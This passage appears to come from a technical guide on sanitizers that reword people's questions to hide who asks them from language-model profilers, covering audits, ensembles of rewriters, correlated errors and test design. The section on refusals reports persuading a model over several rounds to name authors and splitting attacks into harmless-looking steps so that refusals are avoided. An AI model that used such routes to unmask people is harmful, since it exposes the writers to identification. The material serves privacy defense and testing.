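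A simple calculation turns such a test into a measured ε. If an attacker picks the right one of k equally likely candidates with probability a, then

ε ≥ ln[a(k − 1) / (1 − a)]

For the ten Yelp reviewers and noise of ε = 1 per word, the formal total ε was about 208, before allowing for the distances between words. Assuming that all ten wrote equally often, which is only roughly true, the measured ε is 0.8 with the classifier trained on original reviews and 3.2 with the one trained on noised reviews. A lower ε means better privacy, so the same text looks much better protected when tested with the first classifier.

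The original reviews, with no added noise, have a measured ε of only 5.1, although their true ε is infinite. The test used ten candidates and one kind of classifier, so it could not have measured leakage anywhere near 208. A measured value far below the formal limit can therefore mean either that the noise works well or that the test was easy to pass.

Li and colleagues accept that stronger attacks reveal more, and they choose candidates that are easy to tell apart so that their audit finds as much leakage as possible. The audit still gives only a lower limit on leakage, which a better profiler could raise. In tests of DP-BART-PR+, DeepSeek correctly guessed the health condition behind 32.5 percent of the rewritten Reddit posts, compared with 18.5 percent for GPT-4o.

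Differential privacy was appealing because a builder wouldn't have to know how capable the profiler is. That remains true with a total ε of 1 or 2 for everything a questioner sends, but the sanitizer could then rarely send the right question. With an ε in the hundreds, the builder has to rely on testing, and should test the noisy rewriter like any other paraphraser, against the strongest profiler available, trained on the rewriter's noised output.

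## Combining several independent rewriters

If one small rewriter misses "of a morning", another might catch it. A builder can combine several of them in four ways:

1. In a series, each rewriter edits the previous one's output, and the profiler receives only the last version.
2. With random choice, the sanitizer picks one rewriter for each question.
3. With common content, every rewriter produces its own version of the original, and the sanitizer sends only what all the versions share.
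4. With several simulated attackers, a single rewriter edits the text in the usual loop of guessing and editing, but different programs do the guessing.

Running rewriters in series gives the sanitizer several chances to catch each cue. Using several attackers does the same with fewer rewrites, so the text's meaning should change less. Keeping only the content common to all versions also removes accidental wording, such as "at breakfast" in one version and "in the morning" in another. Choosing a rewriter at random catches no additional cues, but it makes it harder for a profiler to learn the patterns in one rewriter's output.

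The random choice should come from a random number generator, because language models are poor at choosing randomly. In *Occluded Oculus*, Dilworth (2026) told a small model to rewrite texts in the voice of a random persona, and the model chose Brazilians more often than people of any other nationality.

### The arithmetic of missed cues

If each of three rewriters misses a cue 30 percent of the time and their misses are independent, all three miss it 0.3³ = 2.7 percent of the time.

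Now suppose that 20 percent of cues are shared blind spots, which all three rewriters always miss, and that each rewriter still misses 30 percent of cues overall. Each must then miss 12.5 percent of the other cues, since 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.30. The share that all three miss is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202

or about 20.2 percent. Adding a fourth or a tenth rewriter can't bring this below 20 percent.

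The table applies both assumptions to the four designs and also includes the mistake of sending the profiler all three versions. It assumes that the simulated attackers miss cues at the same rates and that the editor removes everything they report.

| What the profiler receives | A cue gets through if | Independent misses | 20% shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rewriter's version, fixed or chosen at random | That rewriter misses it | 30% | 30% |
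| The last version from a series of three | All three miss it | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| Only what three versions share | All three keep it | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| One version edited with reports from three attackers | All three attackers miss it | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| All three versions | Any rewriter misses it | 65.7% | 46.4% |

When a message contains ten unrelated cues, a single rewriter misses at least one 97 percent of the time. Using three rewriters in series lowers that to 24 percent if their misses are independent, but only to 89 percent with the shared blind spots.

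False alarms add up too. If each rewriter needlessly changes 10 percent of the harmless details, three rewriters in series can change up to 27 percent.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped for the same benefit from N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program for the same task and the system follows the majority. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They could not discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment.

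Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

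About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed occurred in programs from both universities. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The students made the same mistakes without copying from each other, perhaps because some parts of the task were harder than the rest.

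In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same task to 69 combinations of AI coding tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many had computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' tools.

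Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, leaving those that two or three shared.

### How alike are language models?

A builder needs to know how often different rewriters miss the same cues. One measure is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. In the invented case with 20 percent shared blind spots, the correlation is 0.58. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) gives a rough formula for how many independent models a group is worth:

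effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At 0.58, three rewriters are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 1.7.

Measured correlations are often about that high. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models judge software packages and found a correlation of about 0.52 between their answers, which made the five equivalent to 1.6 independent models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Some of that correlation was unavoidable, because an outcome nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But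 Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

The choice of models can matter a great deal. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with each other. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) recommends considering how alike models are as well as how accurate they are. It also shows that adding more models can't remove the uncertainty caused by difficulties they all share.

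*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering 71 models in pairs on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement on its legal questions, with failing models choosing the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

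That last figure is more encouraging for a sanitizer, because a series of rewriters removes a cue if any one of them catches it. This requires neither a vote nor knowing which rewriter was right. However, with 15 models answering multiple-choice questions, some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. A sanitizer that removes every suspected cue will also make many needless edits.

Using different models helps more than giving one model different instructions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of correct solutions from 88 to 91 percent, 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved 24 percent of the possible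 improvement. Changing the instructions made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. Three copies of one small model, told to look for dialect, emotion and occupation respectively, may therefore miss mostly the same clues.

### Cues that every small model misses

These experiments measured errors in code, forecasts and exam answers, and models' misses on personal cues might overlap more or less than those errors did. Audits of programs that detect personal data are more relevant evidence. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four such detectors on 1,773 documents in which people had marked 11 types of sensitive detail. Seven of those types were not supported by any of the four, so running all four would still miss them. The detectors differed more on US Social Security numbers, where the weakest found 70 percent of the documents containing one and the strongest found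 97 percent.

Combining different kinds of program might help more. In *REDACT* (2026), the largely rule-based detector Presidio found 23 percent of the least sensitive details but only 7 percent of the most sensitive. Four detectors built on trained models did best on the most sensitive details, finding 42 to 77 percent of them. But we can't tell from these averages whether Presidio found anything the others missed, and a detector that finds so little may not add much.

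The rewriters are most likely to all miss the cues that only a stronger model can use. Linking "this left shark thing" to Glendale, Arizona, requires knowledge of the 2015 Super Bowl. If three small models all lack that knowledge, they will all miss the cue, even if three different companies built them.

Nogueira and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The average pair of programs failed together more often than chance would predict, by 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.4 on difficult edge cases. Programs from different weaker models also tended to fail on the same inputs, while those from stronger models failed in more distinctive ways.

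The multiple-choice comparison of 71 models seems to contradict this, because its more accurate models made more similar errors. But it counted how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. A rewriter that overlooks a cue can be wrong in only one way, so Nogueira and colleagues' measure is closer to the sanitizer's problem.

The 20 percent in the arithmetic could therefore be too low for faint cues and too high for obvious ones such as "mum" and "I'm on nights", which at least one of three different rewriters will probably catch. Using several rewriters helps most with cues that one of them overlooks by accident, and much less with cues that none of them can recognize.

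### Several attackers guiding one rewriter

Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation*, tested the use of several simulated attackers before language models became the main tool for disguising authorship. They used Mutant-X, a program that repeatedly replaces words in a text and keeps the changes that lower a built-in classifier's confidence about who wrote it. They replaced its usual single classifier with ten that voted, each trained on a different random selection of 30 features of writing style.

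Researchers rewrote passages of about 500 words, then had 11 attackers choose among five possible authors. The attackers were wrong about 38.0 percent of the texts rewritten using ten classifiers, compared with 21.7 or 18.3 percent of those rewritten using a single classifier, depending on its type. Testing the rewritten texts only against that single classifier could be badly misleading. One type was wrong about 93.7 percent of the texts written to fool it, but an attacker of another type was wrong about only 1.6 percent of the same texts.

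Some of the 11 attackers resembled the ten classifiers, which makes the result look better than it should. Against a separate attribution toolkit that used different features, the ten classifiers still did better than the best single one, 34.3 percent to 24 percent. They also changed the texts a little more, lowering a standard score for similarity to the original from 0.42 or 0.40 to 0.36. Even so, the attackers named the right author for most of the rewritten texts. None of the attackers was much more capable than the classifiers guiding the rewriter, so the experiment did not test the method against a stronger model.

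When Haroon and colleagues built groups of classifiers that disagreed more, the rewritten texts fooled fewer outside attackers, the opposite of what they had expected. They attribute this to Mutant-X's reliance on the group's overall confidence, which is low when the classifiers disagree, even if the group has the right author. Mutant-X then has poor guidance about what to change. A builder can avoid this by acting on any single classifier's confident guess instead of averaging the guesses.

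Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with several modern language models as the attackers. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) describes a partial successor. A language model writes several versions of each post. A neural network that recognizes authors and a simpler program that compares letter sequences then help choose one. The method favors versions that make an account's posts look less like each other and more like other people's.

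The researchers tested this on 250 Reddit users who had written about money trouble. An attacker compared two sets of 16 rewritten posts and ranked the accounts that could have produced both. Against the new method, it scored 39.8, where 100 means always ranking the right account first. Against two older rewriters that treat each post separately, it scored 54.7 and 92.7. With only one post in each set, its score against the new method was as low as 2.2. Choosing the versions together therefore slows the loss of protection as posts accumulate, but doesn't stop it. The attacker also resembled the network that had helped choose the versions, so a less similar attacker might score higher.

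### Rewriters in series

If each rewriter sees only the previous one's output, adding another can't increase the text's total information about the questioner, by the data-processing inequality. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) represents each program as a table of probabilities and a series of programs as the product of their tables, which never leaks more than the first table.

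The strictest program in the series therefore limits how much the whole series can leak. If one stage can output only the 12 warfarin forms, no later rewrite of that form can carry more than 3.6 bits of information about the original message. The limit fails if a later rewriter also reads the original, which a builder might allow to restore lost meaning.

Later rewriters also tend to contribute less. In *A Ship of Theseus* (2023), programs that identify a text's author lost much of their accuracy after the first paraphrase and progressively less after each further one. A second rewriter is more useful when it has a different job. In *Just Rewrite It Again*, a program first adds noise to the text, then a second model, trained largely on public text, rewrites it to recover more of the original meaning. The second rewrite improved privacy as well as meaning.

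Dilworth's longer chain shows how damage can accumulate. It translated a text into Spanish, then German, then back into English, paraphrased it line by line, and had a model rewrite it as a random persona. The paraphraser sometimes replaced a sentence with the same phone number repeated over and over, and no later stage could have recovered what the sentence said. Inserting invisible characters, lookalike letters and alternative spellings worked better than any of these steps, but a profiler can easily strip invisible characters. Dilworth tested only one document.

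### Sending several versions of one question

The profiler may receive several versions of the same question. A sanitizer might send three versions to compare the answers or, more likely, the questioner dislikes an answer and presses "try again", and the sanitizer rewrites the original from scratch. A cue reaches the profiler if any version contains it. If three rewriters each miss 30 percent of cues independently, 2.7 percent of cues get through when each rewrites the previous one's output, but 65.7 percent get through when each rewrites the original and the profiler receives all three versions.

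Random errors also average out. Suppose the sanitizer correctly reports whether someone works nights 73 percent of the time. A profiler that follows the majority of three independent reports is right 82 percent of the time, and with nine reports, 93 percent. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) describes attacks of this kind on databases that add fresh noise to each answer. The problem can also arise without noise. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) examines attacks that combine data releases from organizations that separately anonymized data about overlapping groups of people.

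*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) derives limits on how much information leaks when several programs process the same secret, but a builder can avoid most of the problem by having the sanitizer save its first rewrite and resend it unchanged when the questioner wants another answer. If that rewrite lacks a necessary detail, the questioner can add it from a menu.

### Keeping only what the rewriters agree on

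When the sanitizer keeps only what three versions share, it discards much of the style. One rewriter might write "really worried", another "anxious", and a third might leave out the fear. A program that compares their wording would drop both phrases, and another could write a new question from what remains.

But agreement between rewriters doesn't distinguish details needed for the answer from details that identify the questioner. Three faithful rewriters would all keep "mother", "warfarin" and "grapefruit", and perhaps the night shifts as well. *DP-GTR* (2025) also generates several paraphrases of a question, but it treats the words that recur across them as the likely leaks. In the grapefruit question, "warfarin" would recur, and it is both private and necessary for the answer.

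Requiring agreement can also remove details that the answer needs. If each rewriter independently keeps the recent operation 90 percent of the time, all three keep it only 73 percent of the time.

Like a fixed form, this design protects the questioner mainly by discarding text, without requiring the rewriters to recognize more cues. A single program that passes on only the drug, the food and the recent operation would discard at least as much and would also limit the number of possible outputs.

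Several small models may be more useful for filling in the form. Each could read the grapefruit message and choose values from the same menus. If they disagree about whether "surgery" means an operation, the sanitizer can ask the questioner before sending anything. This check would miss mistakes that all the models make, but the profiler would receive only one completed form, so the limit on how much can leak would stay the same.

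## Testing whether the questioner is hidden

When a sanitizer can send only a few different messages, the builder can calculate a limit on what they reveal. For most other sanitizers, the builder has to attack the output and see what a profiler recovers. A fair test has seven steps:

1. Choose one goal and work out its base rate. The goal might be to name the questioner, to guess whether they work nights, or to tell that two questions came from the same person.
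2. Collect real questions from people who agree to the test and whose names and traits the builder knows.
3. Run the questions through the sanitizer exactly as it would work in use, including any second versions it sends when someone presses "try again".
4. Attack the sanitized questions with the strongest models available, and attack the originals too. If a model can't profile people from the originals, its failure on the sanitized versions means nothing.
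5. Tell another attacker how the sanitizer works and train it on sanitized questions with the right answers attached. If the goal is a trait, test it on people it didn't train on. If the goal is a name, test it on new questions from the same people.
6. Give the attackers several questions from each person at once.
7. Check whether the sanitized questions still get good answers.

The result can depend heavily on whether the profiler has to name the author or pick the author from a list. Opus 4.7 often failed to name Järviniemi from two short messages, but it easily picked the author from a list of about 20 Finns, where a random guess would be right about 5 percent of the time. A profiler that serves one company's staff has such a list, so a test for that company should supply one.

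The attacker should receive only the text. Stevens tested Opus 4.7 in a private chat mode after deleting the account's custom instructions and changing the account name to "Unknown Visitor".

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an attacker tries to name 100 people from one sanitized question each and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when

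p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If the attacker fails in all of 100 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. On a service with a million users, that could be 30,000 people. In general, n trials without a success rule out only rates above about 3/n, so it takes about 300 trials to rule out a rate of 1 percent.

The trials have to be independent. If the 100 questions come from only ten people, the test may amount to little more than ten trials, and a clean result would then be consistent with a rate of up to 26 percent. The sample also has to include the people most at risk. If 3 percent of users have published enough for a model to recognize them, a random sample of 100 has about a 5 percent chance of containing none of them. The builder should recruit some well-published people and report their results separately.

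Tests of whether traits are hidden need more people, because the traits' base rates are often high. With a base rate of 70 percent, an attacker that learns nothing will usually score between 61 and 79 percent on a sample of 100 people. Narrowing that range to between 68 and 72 percent takes about 2,000 people.

### Counting what the sanitizer removed

Counting the names, places and dates the sanitizer masked is a poor measure of what a reader can still infer, though it is an easier test. In an example from Staab and colleagues, a South African school principal praises Belgian beer. Azure's tool masked "Belgian", "students" and "principal" but left "yebo", a Zulu word for "yes". GPT-4 was allowed three guesses at the writer's location and answered "South Africa" each time.

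In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (April 2026), Kim and colleagues measured the gap between masking identifiers and protecting personal facts from inference, using a benchmark of 675 legal and online documents. On 144 court judgments, one program completely masked 99.7 percent of the direct identifiers, such as names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then tried to infer facts about everyone in the judgments, and only 33 percent of those facts were protected. Across 19 combinations of method and model, masking rates exceeded protection rates by 10 to 61 percentage points. The 33 percent figure weights all facts equally, so revealing somebody's sex counts as much as revealing their passport number.

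Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, a benchmark from February, instead estimated whether the remaining details single someone out. GPT-4.1 wrote medical conversations, chatbot sessions and meeting transcripts about invented people whose details came from US census data. After a tool had anonymized each text, GPT-4.1 tried to recover the details. An attack succeeded if it found a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details that fewer than five Americans would probably share them. The table shows how often that happened:

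| Anonymizer | Details stated plainly | Details stated in unusual ways | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Average of 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a general instruction | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Guess-and-edit loop, complete list of details | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Guess-and-edit loop, a third of the list | 44% | 64% | 22% |

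The unusual ways included slang and odd formatting. Krčo and colleagues chose people who could almost certainly be singled out by five of their details, so the rates are higher than they would be for a random person.

The last two rows are the most useful to someone testing a sanitizer. The guess-and-edit loop looked nearly perfect when its list included all 15 types of detail the attacker was looking for. When the list included only five, the attacker's success rate for plainly stated details rose from 2 to 44 percent. A builder who tests only the traits on the sanitizer's list will get a low rate like the 2 percent, so the test should also include traits the sanitizer was not told to hide, such as fear.

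Even the 2 percent may be too low, because GPT-4.1 was both the anonymizer and the final attacker. The figures in the right-hand column may also be too low, because GPT-4.1 succeeded on only 32 percent of those texts before anonymization, and a stronger attacker might find implied details that it missed.

A text with more identifying details is also more likely to reveal at least one. A tool that adds noise to words failed to hide a direct identifier in 33 percent of texts that contained one. When texts contained five, the attacker recovered at least one of them 94 percent of the time. Someone who sends many questions faces a similar risk, so the test should link several questions per person.

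A profiler may also start with some facts about the questioner. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) gave a search program three reworded facts about a patient and had it find the best match in a collection of sanitized records. A language model then compared that record with the original, claim by claim. After Azure's tool removed the identifiers, 74 percent of the original information was still available, with partial matches counting as half.

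The 74 percent figure makes Azure's tool look worse than it was, because the tool was supposed to leave the medical content alone. But it shows how much someone can learn once they find the right record. All the identifier-removing tools scored as more private when only wording was compared than when meaning was compared.

### Choosing and briefing the attacker

Staab and colleagues had several models judge how much the same texts still leaked after GPT-4 had anonymized them in up to five rounds. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B clearly understated the leak. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B largely agreed for the first four rounds, but in the fifth GPT-4 overrated its own anonymization by about 4 percent. The researchers think GPT-4 concentrated on passages that fitted its biased guesses. The model that does the sanitizing should therefore never be the only judge.

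A weaker attacker may still be good enough to compare two sanitizers. Oh and colleagues got almost the same ranking of methods when they replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) made 504 comparisons between versions of texts, using attackers from three model families. Changing the attacker reversed only five of the comparisons, although in another 119 it changed whether the difference was statistically clear.

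However, the builder can't tell from a stable ranking how much the better sanitizer leaks. These attackers were also all language models. Other kinds of program can give results that differ much more, as Malik and Awan's two authorship programs did on rewritten blog posts.

Training can partly make up for an attacker's weakness. After Staab and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on invented comments, it inferred traits nearly as well as the 70B model, or at least came closer to that model's level than to its own level before training. Training on the sanitizer's own output can help even more, as it did for the noised Yelp reviews.

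The attacker also needs to be told how the sanitizer works. Duong and colleagues showed this with a deliberately bad sanitizer that swapped the patient's sex in medical case descriptions, changing "he" to "she" and "wife" to "husband". An attacker that hadn't been told about the swap gave the true sex an average probability of 25 percent, so a score that counts only confidence in the true answer ranked this version as the most private of the eight they compared. When the researchers told the same attacker about the swap, the average rose to 77 percent.

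Even without the explanation, the swapped text ranked sixth out of eight on a measure that counts reliably wrong guesses the same as reliably right ones. A builder can use such a measure as a warning sign. But explaining the rules doesn't always help an attacker, which inferred less after the explanation from every other edited version of those medical texts. It is safest to run the attack with and without the explanation and keep the worse result.

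An attacker can also answer about the wrong person. Duong and colleagues asked an attacker for the sex of people in court judgments and scored its answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.98 for the first person named in each judgment but 0.32 for everyone else, because it tended to give them the first person's sex. The combined score was 0.53, which looks like excellent privacy even though the attacker did almost perfectly on the first person. If the builder asks for "the person's age" in the grapefruit message, the attacker might estimate the mother's, so the builder should ask about the writer.

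### Scoring privacy and usefulness together

Averaging leaks and lost facts separately can understate how often a sanitizer fails. If it leaks a trait in 10 percent of questions and drops a necessary fact from another 10 percent, both averages look good, but the sanitizer has failed on one question in five.

*Privasis* (2026) uses a stricter rule. A text passes only if it keeps every fact on one list and leaks nothing on another. A leak can be a direct statement, a correct inference or a near miss, which is a guess from the sanitized text that is at least as close to the truth as the attacker's guess from the original. For example, if the night worker is a nurse and the attacker guesses "care assistant" from both versions of the message, the second guess is a near miss and the sanitizer fails.

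For the grapefruit question, the list of facts to keep would contain warfarin, grapefruit and the recent operation. A pharmacist should also read the answers, since a sanitized question can contain all three facts and still get a worse answer. In an extreme case, Xin and colleagues found that medical notes generated with differential privacy protected patients well, but a model answered exam questions less accurately with those notes than with no notes.

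### When the model refuses to guess

All these attacks rely on the model performing as well as it can. Krčo and colleagues tried newer models as attackers, but GPT-5 often refused to guess people's attributes, so they used GPT-4.1.

Refusals can be hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8 mostly refused to name authors, and it guessed worse than Opus 4.7. One blogger needed four rounds of persuasion to get any names from Opus 4.8, and the first 20 did not include the right one. Opus 4.7 named the blogger from the same text without persuasion. But Opus 4.8 had earlier recognized the same blogger from 500 words of a different text.

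Observers disagreed about the cause. Some thought Anthropic had trained the model not to identify people. They had noticed Claude's reasoning come suspiciously close to the right person before it gave up. Others thought the model had become less capable, since it also did worse than Opus 4.7 on some unrelated tests.

The distinction matters because a model that is only unwilling to name people might still adapt its answers to them, whereas one that can no longer recognize them can't. The trials with Opus 4.8 were too informal to settle which was the case. Whatever the cause, its failure to name people didn't carry over to later models. Opus 5.5 recognized who wrote about half of Desai and colleagues' conference reviews.

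A builder should therefore count refusals separately from wrong guesses. In one of Duong and colleagues' comparisons, whether one editor was clearly more private than another depended on how they treated refusals. The builder can also avoid many refusals by splitting the attack into steps. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block their method, because its steps of summarizing, searching and ranking each look harmless alone.

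### Comparing the answers

The builder can also test for the effects of profiling without asking the model to guess anything. Suppose 50 frightened people and 50 calm ones each ask, in their own words, whether a relative on warfarin can eat grapefruit. The sanitizer rewrites all 100 messages, and the builder sends each one in a new session. A separate program then reads only the answers and classifies each one as a reply to a frightened or a calm person. By chance it would usually get between 40 and 60 right, so a score well above 60 means that something about the questioners affected the answers.

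Different answers may not mean that the model inferred fear. The sanitizer might drop the operation more often from frightened people's messages, which would change the answers even if the model had no idea who was asking. The builder can check for this by comparing the sanitized texts. The builder should also send the model the original messages. If even those get the same answers, this question can't reveal whether the model adapts to fear.

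This test misses inferences that don't affect the answer being tested. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes an experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, in which the researcher altered the model's internal activity to make it treat the user as a child, an adolescent, an adult or an older adult. When asked for books or films, the "child" version suggested *The Hobbit* and the "older adult" version suggested *The Art of War*. But when asked about managing money, both gave the same three tips. Someone who compared only the money answers would have concluded that the model did not distinguish between a child and an older adult.

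The builder should therefore include questions where there is something to gain from exploiting the trait, such as whether to take a refund or a voucher. Even then, a model might behave well in the test and exploit a weakness later in a longer conversation. Small effects and effects on a few individuals are also easy to miss, as the Transluce experiments with swapped identities showed.

### Reading the model's internal activity

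As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. If the model is open, a builder can train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict a trait from those numbers.

The Llama experiment used 600 invented conversations, each labeled with the user's age group. The researcher added "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation and recorded the activations in each of the model's 28 layers, then trained probes to predict the age group from those activations. Some of the probes reached 95 percent accuracy. But when the researcher asked the model directly for the user's age group, it usually answered "child", whatever the right answer was. A builder who relied on that answer would have greatly underestimated how much information about the user's age the activations contained.

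The 95 percent accuracy is less impressive than it seems. Each probe only distinguished one age group from the other three, so if the groups were equally common, always answering "no" would be right 75 percent of the time. The conversations also contained obvious cues, such as a child asking about dinosaurs.

To test a sanitizer, the builder would run sanitized questions through an open model and train a new probe for each trait. If the probe for night work does better than the base rate on people it wasn't trained on, the sanitized questions still contain some sign of night work.

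A probe can be wrong in both directions, and one error is detecting a cue that the model never uses. To check for this error, the builder can alter the activations and see whether the answers change. When the researcher pushed Llama's activations toward the user's true age group, the model became better at stating that age group.

A simple probe may also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. Probes work only on models whose activations the builder can read, which excludes the strongest commercial ones. If a probe finds nothing about the questioner in a small open model, a more capable profiler might still find something.

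### Stored questions and later models

A service that keeps the questions people send can give them to a better model later, so a test against the current model can quickly go out of date. Fable 5.2 recognized far more Reddit users than Opus 5.5, which was less than two months older.

Stored questions can also become easier to trace even if the models don't improve. Lermen and colleagues warn that the chance of linking an account to a person rises with each small detail the person posts. If the night worker starts a blog next year about caring for a parent after surgery, a profiler can compare it with this year's questions.

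The builder should keep the sanitized test questions and attack them again whenever a stronger model comes out. If a new model succeeds, the builder can improve the sanitizer for future questions but can't take back the ones already sent. An outdated test therefore matters most for questions that would still be damaging in ten years, such as those about an illness or a crime.

A bound on the output stays valid even as profiling models get stronger. This is true of the 12-bit limit for a bank of 4,096 questions, and of a differential privacy guarantee if the sanitizer added the required noise. But neither covers an account name that the service has stored with the question.
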